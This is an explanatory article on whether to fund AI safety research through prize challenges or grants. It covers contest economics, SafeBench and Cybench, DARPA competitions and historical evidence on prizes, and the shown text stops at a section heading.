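# Prize challenges in AI safety research, and why some funders decline to support them

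## What a prize challenge is and how it differs from a grant

A prize challenge is a competition in which a funder announces a problem and rules in advance, then pays for the best results or the first that qualify. A grant is money that a funder gives a selected applicant to carry out proposed work, and the applicant keeps it whether or not the work succeeds. Economists call grants push funding because they pay for effort, and prizes pull funding because they pay for results.

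AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, through malfunction or misuse, and how to measure and prevent that harm. AI companies do much of this work, but outsiders often cannot check their tests, and companies earn little from findings that mainly help regulators and competitors. Foundations and governments therefore fund some of the research.

Some of these outside funders also pay for prize challenges, while others support only research. Those in the second group may explicitly refuse to pay for challenges, have an eligibility rule that happens to exclude them, or not mention them at all. It is a mistake to confuse these cases.

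### One problem, a grant and a prize

Both grants and prizes have funded work on measuring how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for new benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmarks were to test LLM agents, which are large language models (LLMs) run inside a program that can execute commands, so that they can act on a computer as well as answer questions. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks mostly scored chatbots on self-contained questions, and so could not settle how soon agents might do large-scale damage. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including computing costs.

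Researchers submitted expressions of interest, and the funder chose among them. It gave $2,937,000 to a Stanford team led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, and $2,077,350 to a New York University team for much the same task, according to Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Together, the two grants made up about a fifth of the $25 million that the call had awarded when it closed in July 2024. The call required every project to produce a benchmark, so a proposal to hold a contest for other people's benchmarks would have been a poor fit. But its list of ineligible projects does not include contests, so the requirement was not a judgment about prizes.

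The prize came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, and was funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. CAIS opened its competition, SafeBench, on 25 March 2024 and took entries until 25 February 2025. In its *USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*, CAIS offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for benchmarks that assess AI safety. A benchmark that was already public at the launch could not win, but a team that had published one since then could submit its paper. CAIS received nearly a hundred submissions. The judges considered how clearly each one assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements. CAIS announced the results in a newsletter issue, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. One of the $50,000 winners was Cybench, a Stanford benchmark that Liang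 co-authored.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams of security specialists race to exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden string. It graded each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best AI agents of that summer solved only tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. The researchers published everything and noted that comparable tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI were not open for others to run.

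Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements for funding Cybench, but do not name the grant. Good Ventures dates the $2.9 million award to July 2024 in its record, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Cybench was released on 19 August, so much of the work probably predates the formal award. Whichever grant it was, the benchmark had received push funding before the SafeBench judges saw it.

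The prize equals less than 2 per cent of the Stanford grant. Split evenly among Cybench's 27 authors, it would come to about $1,850 each, too little to have financed the research. Open Philanthropy bore the financial risk of the Stanford project, since the researchers would have been paid even if they had produced nothing useful. In SafeBench, by contrast, entrants or their employers bore the cost of some ninety submissions that won nothing.

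Open Philanthropy had to judge a team before there was any work to look at. Applicants always know more about their own ability than a funder does, which makes it hard to choose well, a problem economists call adverse selection. CAIS could compare finished benchmarks without judging who was competent, but it could not easily know whether its prize had caused any of them. The work that nobody would have done without the funding is the funding's additionality. Cybench had a grant and was public six months before the deadline, so the additionality of its $50,000 prize is doubtful, though a single winner is weak evidence about the other entrants.

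### Six instruments and three questions

Prizes and grants are two of several ways to pay for research. These methods differ in when the funder pays, who chooses the recipient, and who bears the cost if the work fails.

| Instrument | When the funder pays | Who chooses the recipient | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Usually before or during the work | The funder, from proposals | Mostly the funder |
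| Research contract | In stages, as the contractor does the agreed work | The buyer, from bids | Mostly the buyer |
| Inducement prize | After a result qualifies | Judges or a test, from finished entries | The entrants |
| Recognition prize | After the work, often long after | A committee, from past achievements | Whoever paid for the work at the time |
| Bounty | Each time someone hands in a qualifying item | The sponsor, by checking each item against standing terms | Searchers who find nothing |
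| Advance market commitment | On each unit it buys | The specification: any product that meets it is eligible | The developer |

A prize challenge is the usual form of inducement prize, which a sponsor offers in advance to prompt new work. A recognition prize, such as the Nobel, rewards work that was not done in response to a set problem. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a McKinsey survey of 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 in a review written for Open Philanthropy. Inducement prizes accounted for 3 per cent of the prize money before 1991 and 78 per cent by 2007. The two types can overlap. SafeBench was an inducement prize by its rules, but it worked much like a recognition prize for a team that would have published its benchmark anyway.

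A grant differs from a research contract in what the payer wants. Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency uses a grant agreement when it mainly wants to support a recipient in carrying out a public purpose, and a contract when it is buying something for the government's own use. Contractors receive payment in increments for work performed. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats this as the key contrast with competitions, whose sponsors generally pay only for success.

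A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each qualifying item, typically a report of a security flaw, and it has no single winner. The online list *Challenges or prizes related to top problems* includes both prizes and bounties. SafeBench, a prize challenge, has a closing date, while huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, is listed with a "rolling" deadline.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if someone develops it to specification. Donors have tried this with a pneumococcal vaccine. According to Rethink Priorities, a prize normally pays a lump sum for an innovation, whereas an advance market commitment pays per unit and is meant to get the product made.

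The last column of the table is a simplification. If nobody wins, the sponsor keeps the prize money but has still paid to run the contest. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a set course. No vehicle finished, so DARPA kept the money. A year later it offered $2 million and had a winner.

Entrants run the risk that the prize money will disappear, however good their work is. Before SafeBench, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced a similar contest worth up to $500,000, with support from the Future Fund regranting program. A commenter on the announcement, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, later wrote that the organisers had cancelled the contest, and guessed that they had lost the funding. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section forbids federal agencies to announce a contest until they have all the prize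 money, either as appropriated funds or as a written commitment from an outside source.

Many competitions combine advance funding with prizes. In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that found and repaired software flaws, each of the seven finalist teams received $750,000 in advance to build its system, and the top prize was $2 million. In an Amazon AI security contest, every team received $250,000 in sponsorship plus cloud computing credits, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the winners earned another $250,000. Advance funding lets teams without savings or a rich employer enter, but the sponsor takes back part of the risk and has to pick teams early.

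### Names that mislead

A programme with "challenge" in its title may award grants rather than prizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a Challenge Fund that uses the language of a prize, inviting researchers to "submit their solution" to a "Challenge Statement". But the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes an ordinary grant scheme, with awards of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants from universities and non-profits first send an expression of interest. Those on the shortlist then develop a full proposal with a "Research Sponsor", a member of the institute's staff who does not provide the money, and the institute decides whom to fund. It wants to fund research "that would not otherwise occur".

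The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund is a grant programme, even though it pays researchers after they do the work. According to the institute's own page, it pays monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones. According to the government's listing of the same scheme, *AISI Challenge Fund*, it pays at the end of the project, once the institute has approved a final evaluation report. Researchers on those terms must find the money to carry the work in the meantime. But in both versions the institute picks recipients before they start, and payment doesn't depend on beating other projects or solving the problem.

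"Grand Challenges" is an even worse label, because it is used for both grants and prizes. The Gates Foundation has used it since 2003 for a family of global health and development programmes that award grants to selected proposals. In at least one of them, a grantee with promising results can apply for more funding, which led Rethink Priorities to call the model a hybrid of push and pull. DARPA's Grand Challenges were prizes. The AI Grand Challenges Act, a bill that three US senators announced in 2024 and that CSET described in a later article, would also have the National Science Foundation run prize competitions.

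### The four roles in a challenge

A prize challenge has four roles, whereas a grant needs only a funder and a recipient. Much of the disagreement over whether to support challenges concerns who should fill the four roles.

The sponsor provides the money. The administrator writes the rules, recruits and checks entrants, hosts tests, organises judges, settles disputes and pays winners. Entrants do the work, and judges assess the entries against the criteria. In SafeBench, Schmidt Sciences was the sponsor, CAIS was the administrator, and a panel judged the entries.

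One organisation can hold several roles. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for a contest to collect questions, the company Scale AI supplied the prize pool, and its staff judged the submissions with the Center's organisers. The terms barred Scale AI's employees and contractors from winning. Under American law, judges in a federal competition may come from inside or outside the sponsoring agency, but may not have a personal or financial interest in any entrant.

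The same law lets an agency use a contract or a grant to have a company, a non-profit, or a state or local government run the whole challenge. A funder that gives only grants can therefore still support a prize challenge, if it is willing to give a grant for running one.

### How much money prizes move

Prizes remain a very small part of public research funding. Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 competitions by US federal agencies between 2010 and 2020, with purses totalling about $243 million. That is roughly 0.02 per cent of the over $1.3 trillion the federal government spent on research and development in the same period. Actual spending on prizes was higher, because agencies did not enter every competition in the government archive they used, and purses exclude administrative costs. Even ten times as much would be about 0.2 per cent of research and development spending.

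Federal competitions offered about $300,000 each on average, a tenth of the Stanford grant. Only 71 of the 814 competitions dealt with AI, and they offered $21 million in total. Crawford and Wulkan urged agencies to hold more, including some on AI safety and security.

Federal use of prize competitions has since grown. CSET found 129 federal competitions in 2024, including 27 on AI or cybersecurity with $36.1 million in awards, nearly all from the Defense Department. The 2024 total exceeds the AI total for the previous decade, but it includes cybersecurity contests that did not involve AI, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

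## Who bears the risk: the economics of paying for results

Because a prize moves the risk of failure from the funder to the entrants, it affects who takes part, how hard they try, and how many of them duplicate each other's work. Economists have modeled all these effects, but Rethink Priorities found no consensus in the theory on when to choose prizes over grants or patents. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that one can compare ways of paying for research only within a specific creative environment. The choice depends largely on what the funder can observe and what losses the researchers can bear.

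### What the funder does not know

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. According to *Prizes vs Patents*, a later summary of this literature, his paper treats the best choice as depending on what the sponsor knows. A patent pays according to what buyers will spend, so the sponsor doesn't have to estimate the invention's value, but the resulting monopoly raises prices. A sponsor offering a prize must estimate that value in advance but doesn't need to know who can produce the invention. A sponsor signing a contract must also choose a competent team.

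The argument for prizes assumes that researchers know things the sponsor does not. A sponsor that knew as much as they did could hire the right team at the right price. Patents do little to reward AI safety findings that few companies would pay for, so the remaining options are to pay a chosen team or offer a prize.

A prize can reduce adverse selection by discouraging teams that know they are unlikely to succeed. Suppose half the teams able to work on a problem have a 50 per cent chance of solving it and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. Each team knows its own chance, and an attempt costs $20,000. If a funder gives grants to teams at random, 30 per cent of the grants produce a solution, at about $67,000 per solution. If it instead promises $41,000 to every team that solves the problem, a strong team tries because it expects to receive $20,500, slightly more than the attempt costs,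 while a weak team expects only $4,100 and stays out. The funder then pays $41,000 per solution, close to the $40,000 it would pay if it could identify the strong teams and give grants only to them.

Real grant-makers read proposals and check track records, so they do better than random choice, and the prize's advantage is smaller than in the example. In *AI safety prizes*, a 2026 essay on when donors should use prizes, Oscar Delaney recommends them where the winner is hard to predict. If one team is the obvious choice, he writes, the funder should just pay that team in advance.

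The example also assumes that every team has $20,000 to spare and does not mind risking it. If that is not true, the prize selects for wealth as well as ability, because a strong team without savings may stay out while a weak team whose employer covers its costs enters.

Funders also have trouble seeing how hard a grantee works, a problem that economists call moral hazard. This seems to favor prizes, because a team that does nothing gets nothing, but it is not a decisive argument for them, because a grant can also encourage effort that the funder can't see. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) examines a project that needs two inputs, only one of which the funder can observe, and whose prospects the researcher knows better than the funder does. A funder can observe computing time, for instance, more easily than careful thought. If more computing time makes careful thought more productive,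 a grant that pays for the computing also gives the researcher a reason to think harder, provided that she gains something from success, such as a publication. The paper compares this with models of workers who have several complementary tasks, where a stronger incentive on one task increases effort on the others.

### How much effort a purse buys

In the standard model of a contest, often called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one entrant spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it wins a prize V with probability x/(x + Y), so its expected gain is Vx/(x + Y) − x.

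The entrant spends more until one extra dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equal entrants, Y is (n − 1)x, and each one spends:

x = (n − 1)V/n²

Each entrant wins with probability 1/n, so its expected gain is V/n − (n − 1)V/n², or V/n².

With a purse of $100,000 and ten entrants, each entrant spends $9,000 and expects to gain $1,000. Together they spend $90,000, nearly as much as the sponsor pays, but only $9,000 of that goes into the winning entry. If the other nine entries are of no use to anyone, the sponsor has paid $100,000 for work that cost $9,000 to produce.

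A fixed cost of taking part, such as the computing time needed to run a model at all, can reduce the number of entrants. If entry costs $4,000, ten entrants would each lose money on average. An entrant breaks even only if V/n² is at least $4,000, which limits the field to five. Each of the five then spends a further $16,000. Together they spend $80,000 plus $20,000 in entry costs, which is exactly what the sponsor pays out.

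A sponsor with an extra $30,000 could increase the purse or pay part of the entry costs. The table compares the two, along with a case in which entrants doubt that the sponsor will pay.

| Contest | Entrants | Further effort by each | Total further effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 purse, no entry cost, ten teams available | 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| $100,000 purse, $4,000 entry cost | 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 |
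| $130,000 purse, $4,000 entry cost | 5 | $20,800 | $104,000 |
| $100,000 purse, $4,000 entry cost, sponsor gives each team $3,000 in computing credits | 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| $100,000 purse, $4,000 entry cost, entrants see an 80 per cent chance of payment | 4 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The larger purse produces more total effort but attracts no new teams, while the credits bring in five more teams, each of which tries less hard. This matches a pattern reported in Rethink Priorities' review: with fewer entrants, each puts in more effort, but a particularly good solution is less likely. The better use of $30,000 therefore depends on whether the sponsor needs one thorough attempt or many different ones.

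In the model, entrants are equally able, know how many rivals they have and care only about the money, so their combined spending never exceeds the prize. However, the historian Zorina Khan, whom Rethink Priorities cites, found that competitors for historical prizes generally spent more than the award was worth. They may have wanted publicity or future customers, or overestimated their chances.

### When duplicate attempts are worth paying for

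Having several teams work on the same problem can be worthwhile because it raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If five teams each have an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 per cent.

Each added team raises the chance of success by less than the one before it. The second adds 16 percentage points and the fifth about 8. If an attempt costs $20,000, as it does for the five teams in the table that pay to enter, the second team is worth its cost when a solution is worth more than $125,000, and the fifth only when a solution is worth more than about $244,000. Duplicate attempts make the most sense when a solution is valuable and each attempt is cheap.

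The calculation also holds only if the attempts differ. If all five teams use the same method, and it works either for everyone or for no one, five attempts have the same 20 per cent chance as one. In an intermediate case, a shared method might have a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and each team a 50 per cent chance of making a sound method work. One team still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but at least one of five succeeds only 39 per cent of the time, and adding more teams cannot raise that chance above 40 per cent.

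A grant-maker can choose five teams with five different methods, but a prize sponsor has to accept the methods that entrants choose, and entrants may have good reason to choose the same one. Suppose that one method has a 40 per cent chance of working and another, unrelated method has a 10 per cent chance. Each method works for every team that tries it or for none, and successful teams split the purse. If all five teams choose the better method, each expects 8 per cent of the purse. A team that switched alone to the other method would expect 6.8 per cent, so nobody switches. The contest then has a 40 per cent chance of producing a solution, while a funder that paid just two teams, one for each method, would have a 46 per cent chance.

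A prize's sponsor has little reason to worry about this waste, because the losing teams bear the loss. A funder that cares about the whole field should worry, since those researchers could have worked on something else. Delaney lists this as a drawback of prizes, which can draw people away from research that would have been more important. He also warns that competitors have less reason to share early results and tools, so each team may have to repeat steps another has already completed. He proposes paying smaller prizes along the way for partial results, or even promising failures, if the team shares what it found.

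### Contests for problems that may have no solution

Entrants in the standard contest know that someone will win. In research, nobody may know whether the problem can be solved, and every failed attempt makes a solution look less likely. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study this situation in *Contests for Experimentation*. They assume that all teams are equally uncertain whether the innovation is feasible, and that the sponsor cannot see their effort or fine them for failing. They also assume that teams do not mind risk, and that the sponsor can commit to the rules and needs only one success.

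The obvious design is a public, winner-takes-all contest, in which the sponsor announces each success at once and gives the whole purse to the first team to succeed. Halac and colleagues show that this is better than any other public contest, and better than any other winner-takes-all contest, however much the sponsor discloses. But a sponsor can sometimes do better by changing both rules together, hiding all results until the deadline and then dividing the purse equally among the teams that succeeded.

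Their simplest version, with two teams and two rounds, shows why. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a solution and, if it does, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The purse is $100,000 and an attempt costs $9,000. Both teams try in the first round. If both fail and learn of each other's failure, the chance that a solution exists falls to 20 per cent. The table gives the expected winnings from a second attempt for a team that failed in the first round. The figures for the public contests are for the case where the other team has failed too.

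| | First to succeed takes all | Successful teams share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor announces results after each round | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Sponsor hides results until the end | $6,250 | $10,417 |

A second attempt is worth $9,000 only if the contest both hides results and shares the prize. Each team then knows that its rival may already have succeeded, in which case the problem has a solution and a second attempt has a 50 per cent chance of earning half the prize. If the rival failed, the team doesn't hear the discouraging news. Hiding results without sharing the prize makes a second attempt less worthwhile, because a team can then win only if its rival has failed. Sharing the prize without hiding results makes no difference to a team after both have failed, and it can tempt a team to wait and learn from its rival's first attempt.

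In the public winner-takes-all contest, both teams stop after a failed first round, and the chance of at least one success is 37.5 per cent. When the sponsor hides results and shares the prize, the chance rises to 46.9 per cent, but a team may keep working after its rival has already solved the problem.

The result depends on one team's failure being bad news for the others. If the teams' methods are unrelated, or if everyone already knows that the problem has a solution, hiding results has no benefit and the public winner-takes-all contest is best. A sponsor that wants several successes has a simpler reason to split the prize money. SafeBench, which was meant to produce a range of benchmarks, offered eight prizes.

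Halac and colleagues also find that in a public winner-takes-all contest, the chance of success does not depend on how many teams enter. All the teams keep trying until their shared estimate of feasibility falls so low that another attempt is no longer worthwhile. More teams reach that point sooner, but the total effort is the same. So a sponsor that advertises widely gains nothing from the extra entrants unless they bring different methods or abilities, or have lower costs.

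The case for secrecy does not apply directly to safety research. In the model, knowing about a rival's failure only helps a team decide whether to stop. Real teams also learn from failures how to improve their next attempt, and other researchers need to know which protections do not work. A sponsor can reduce this conflict between secrecy and sharing by hiding results until the contest ends and then publishing everything, but a long contest delays findings that others could have used.

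### Savings, risk and trust

In the contest with an entry cost, each of the five teams spends $20,000 before it knows the outcome, and four of them get nothing back. Established companies can absorb such losses and may enter many contests, so that their winnings cover the entries that fail. A graduate student or a small non-profit may not be able to afford even one entry, even if it has a good chance of winning.

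Even people who can afford to enter may decline. A researcher with $30,000 in savings who entered the ten-entrant contest would spend $9,000 for a one-in-ten chance of $100,000. On average she would gain $1,000, but she would probably lose nearly a third of her savings, and losing a dollar usually matters more to people who have less money. If she values each doubling of her wealth equally, a common assumption in economics, entering is as bad for her as losing about $5,000 for certain. To attract her, a sponsor would have to offer a much larger purse or cover some of her costs.

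Fu, Lu and Lu (2012), in *Incentivizing R&D*, ask how a sponsor should divide a fixed budget between a prize and subsidies to the competing firms. They assume the sponsor wants to improve the quality of the winning product and that subsidies make the firms more efficient. The two kinds of payment then reinforce each other, because the subsidy makes effort more productive and the prize gives firms a reason to exert it. The harder the innovation is to achieve, the more of the budget should go to subsidies. Depending on the conditions, the sponsor should give more help to either the weaker or the stronger firm.

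Their case for subsidies depends on the money making a team better at the work, as access to computing time or expert advice might, not on the team being poor or afraid of risk. A payment that a team could keep would not have this effect. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge fits the pattern, though a single contest cannot confirm it. The task was hard, and the advance payments to finalists totaled more than twice the top prize.

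Entrants also take the risk that a sponsor will refuse to pay. Before a contest, the sponsor wants to promise a large reward so that people will work. If entrants then publish their work, the sponsor can use it without paying, and may be tempted to read its own criteria narrowly and announce that nobody has won. Entrants who expect this will stay away. In the last row of the earlier table, a one-in-five chance that the sponsor won't pay reduces the field from five teams to four and total further effort by a quarter.

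Halac and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the sponsor can bind itself. Real sponsors have to earn trust, for example by setting the money aside, appointing independent judges and writing criteria that leave little room for argument. A contest with hidden results requires more trust than a public one, because entrants cannot see who else has succeeded during the contest. Delaney advises donors to hold the money in a reputable fund that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Grantees, by contrast, worry much less about a funder's good faith once they have been paid.

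### Contracts as an alternative to cash

A sponsor that needs a product as well as an idea can reward the inventor with the contract to make the product. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) models a buyer that wants firms to invent something and must then choose one to build it. The buyer can see how valuable an invention is but not how hard the inventor worked. Each firm knows only its own building costs. Firms will not accept a contract on which they expect to lose money, and the buyer cannot spend more than the project is worth.

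If the buyer could see building costs, it should follow the conventional advice to reward a good invention with cash and hire the cheapest builder. But when costs are private, Che and colleagues find that the building contract should be the main reward. The buyer should favour the inventor for the contract when the invention is valuable and put the inventor at a disadvantage when it is poor. It should add cash only for especially valuable inventions.

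A firm can make a profit on a contract when the buyer cannot see its costs, because the buyer cannot push the price down to match them. If the buyer tilts the competition slightly towards the inventor, the inventor has a better chance of earning that profit and so a stronger reason to invent. A slight tilt changes the winner only when the inventor's costs are already close to the best rival's, so the buyer loses very little. Che and colleagues note that the argument would fail if the buyer could charge firms a fee in advance, because the buyer could then recover their profits and would do better to pay inventors in cash.

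Chile and South Korea already reward inventors in this way, by giving extra points in the bidding to firms that proposed an innovative project themselves. A government that wanted a secure chip or a monitoring system for data centres could do the same. But a non-profit that holds a contest for safety benchmarks usually has nothing to buy afterwards, so it can't offer a contract and has to rely on cash and prestige.

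Che and colleagues also find that when several firms compete, the buyer should never split a cash prize. Halac and colleagues make a case for sharing, but in a contest where teams are unsure whether the invention is feasible. Sharing helps there because it keeps teams working when they might otherwise take a rival's failure as a sign to stop. Che and colleagues' model doesn't include this kind of learning, so splitting the cash would only weaken the reward for the best invention.

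### Paying later

Prizes let donors keep their money until the work is finished. Delaney thinks this matters a great deal for people who have recently become rich from AI. If their investments are growing very fast, he argues, the advantage of paying a prize later instead of a grant now "could easily be a >2x multiplier". He adds that more capable AI systems might by then help judge the entries, saving scarce experts' time.

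Suppose a donor has $1 million in shares that will double in value within a year. The donor can give $1 million in grants today or promise a $2 million prize for next year. The prize is twice as large, but the entrants must pay for a year of work themselves. If they can borrow at 5 per cent, or would otherwise have earned 5 per cent on their savings, the prize can support about $1.9 million of work now, as long as they do not mind the risk of losing. If they could also have doubled their money, it supports only $1 million of work, the same as the grants.

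A reader of Delaney's essay objected that the advantage exists only if the funder expects a higher return than the entrants do. Many academics and non-profit researchers, who do not own shares in AI companies, probably do expect a lower return. But they are often the people who can least afford to work for a year without pay. Investors could advance them the money in return for part of the prize, but might want the same high returns as the funder.

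Fast-growing investments are also risky, so keeping the purse in them conflicts with Delaney's own advice to hold it somewhere safe. The donor's $1 million earns the high return only if it stays in the shares. If the shares might halve in value instead of doubling, the most the donor can safely promise is $500,000, less than it could have granted today. If the donor sells the shares to guarantee the purse, it gives up the growth that was the reason for waiting.

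When research is urgent, a prize also delays teams that need money before they can start, because the donor cannot fund them while it is saving for the purse. Teams that can pay their own way can start as soon as the donor announces the prize. If waiting a year would make a result half as useful, the donor's investment would have to double in that year just to make up for the loss. With a more ordinary return of 20 per cent, waiting is a bad choice if the result would lose more than a sixth of its value.

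AI safety research can go out of date quickly. Delaney gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, where researchers have lost much of their enthusiasm for a tool called the sparse autoencoder. He warns that a prize for a particular approach in this field could be far less relevant within a year. His argument for paying later is more convincing for problems that will still matter in several years and that well-funded teams can start on immediately.

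Long delays also reduce what a prize is worth to the people it is meant to motivate. Another reader of Delaney's essay proposed a $1 billion scheme in which ten successive juries would each award $10 million for the work that most helped things go well in a given year. The first jury would decide one year after the work and the last ten years after it. The later juries would know much more about which work had mattered. But to a researcher who could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, $10 million after ten years is worth about $3.9 million at the time of the work, even if she is certain to win.

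## Whether prizes draw new effort and new people

A contest's additionality is the work that would not have happened without it, which may be much less than the total work entrants do. Suppose a sponsor offers $100,000 for a solution to a safety problem, and twenty teams each spend $10,000 on it. Ten of them would have done the same work anyway, six put aside other safety projects to enter, and four had never worked on safety. The sponsor can report $200,000 of effort, but the contest added only $100,000 of work on the problem and $40,000 of safety research overall.

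Sponsors rarely have figures on how much new effort a prize drew, because nobody can observe what the entrants would otherwise have done. A winner may have had a grant for the same work, as the Cybench team did. Losing teams usually leave no record of how many hours they spent or what other work they neglected.

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, found only one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more innovation. That study covers farm machinery in the 19th and early 20th centuries. The rest of the evidence is case studies, small experiments, and research on how prizes affect collaboration or attention.

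### What entrants spend

Much of the case for prizes rests on leverage, the ratio of entrants' spending to the prize money. Rethink Priorities collected estimates ranging from 2 to 50. For the Ansari X Prize, which paid $10 million for a private suborbital spaceflight, one source put entrants' spending at $100 million or more and another at 40 times the prize money. Rethink Priorities had not checked the figures and suspected that its sources had calculated them differently. It also warned that researchers may have ignored prizes that attracted little interest. It guessed that the ratio for an average large prize was between 2 and 10.

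Lists of famous prizes have a similar bias. *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a list that AI Impacts published and describes as incomplete, marks no prize as having ended unclaimed. But the economic historian Zorina Khan, whose work Rethink Priorities summarises, found that sponsors in the 18th and 19th centuries never awarded most of the prizes they offered.

Even an accurate leverage figure does not measure how much research spending a prize added. A company adds new money to research if it pays for a team out of an advertising budget that would otherwise have sponsored a yacht race. But the leverage figure rises by the same amount if the company enters a project its laboratory was already running, which adds no new money.

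### A century of farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) is the one study of innovation output. It covers the annual competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. The society announced its prizes a year ahead and then tested the entries, often on working farms. Inventors made 15,032 entries and won 1,986 awards. The economists matched the entries to British patents and measured how the numbers of entrants and patents for each type of machinery changed when the society offered more money or medals for it.

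This comparison could mislead if the society offered prizes for machines that inventors were already improving. But in 1855 it adopted a three-year rotation, with prizes for tillage and drainage implements one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed in the third. Inventors' interests are unlikely to have followed the same cycle, so the years from 1856 to 1872, when the rotation was in force, give the most reliable estimates.

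| What the society added | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | No detectable effect | Less than 1% more |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | No detectable effect | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | No detectable effect | 12–16% more |

Prizes clearly brought in entrants, but their effect on patents is much less certain. The effect on patents appears only in the rotation years, and the society announced just 16 gold medals in the whole period, so the gold medal estimates are based on few cases. Brunt and colleagues also looked at patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that the inventions had value. In the rotation years, a gold medal was associated with 23 per cent more of these patents, but the result weakened once the researchers controlled for the prize money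 offered at the same time.

The economists then asked whether inventors had simply moved from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those switched categories. New prizes did not make switching measurably more likely. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prizes what farmers needed. If so, counting only entrants leaves out part of a prize's effect.

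Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas conclude in their working paper that redirected effort cannot explain the increase in patents, but in the abstract of the published article (2012) they say that it explains part of the increase. They also acknowledge in the working paper that some inventors may have held back their work until the right year of the rotation, or patented a machine only because they were about to show it in public. In either case, patents would rise in the year of the show without more invention.

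The timing of the patents suggests that the best inventions depended least on the prizes. Among patented entries, 29 per cent of the losers' applications date from the year of the show, compared with 16 per cent of the winners'. Some winners may have waited to see whether their machine won before paying to patent it. But the pattern would also arise if many winners had been working on their machines anyway.

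### Outsiders and crowds

Prizes may also attract people whom a grant-maker would never have thought to fund. The best evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer rewards for solutions to scientific problems that their own laboratories have not solved. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 of these problems, which drew over 12,000 scientists. Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from that of the problem.

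This does not mean that a chemist chosen at random would do better at a biology problem than a biologist, because solvers picked their own problems, and an outsider who bothers to send in an answer probably has a particular idea. The companies' specialists had also already tried the methods of their own field. About 30 per cent of the problems were solved, and most solvers drew at least partly on solutions they already had, so the website seems to have been better at finding existing knowledge in unexpected places than at paying for new research. Such knowledge can still be very valuable to a company that had been stuck, and sharing it takes the solver little effort.

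A sponsor might want as many entrants as possible if useful ideas can come from anywhere, but each entrant may try less hard when there are more competitors. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) measured both effects in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write software. Between 2001 and 2007, TopCoder held regular contests in which programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems and were scored automatically. It divided them into groups of up to 20, which worked on the same problems but competed for separate prizes. The groups differed in size more or less by chance because some people signed up but didn't appear.

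Across 9,661 contests on 645 problems, each additional competitor lowered the average score by about five points. The average was around 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by roughly 9 per cent. The best score in the group fell less, and on some problems it rose.

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that having many competitors helps with problems that combine several areas of knowledge, where programmers cannot tell in advance which approach will work, and hurts with problems from a single area. In one single-area problem, programmers had to calculate how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball tactics needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 programmers who opened it produced a working solution.

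The TopCoder data come from people who had already joined the site and reached its top division, so they cannot show that contests bring anyone new into programming. Everyone also worked for the same 75 minutes. In a research contest that lasts a year, people who think their chances are poor can stop after a week, so adding competitors may reduce effort much more than in a 75-minute one.

### The driverless-vehicle races

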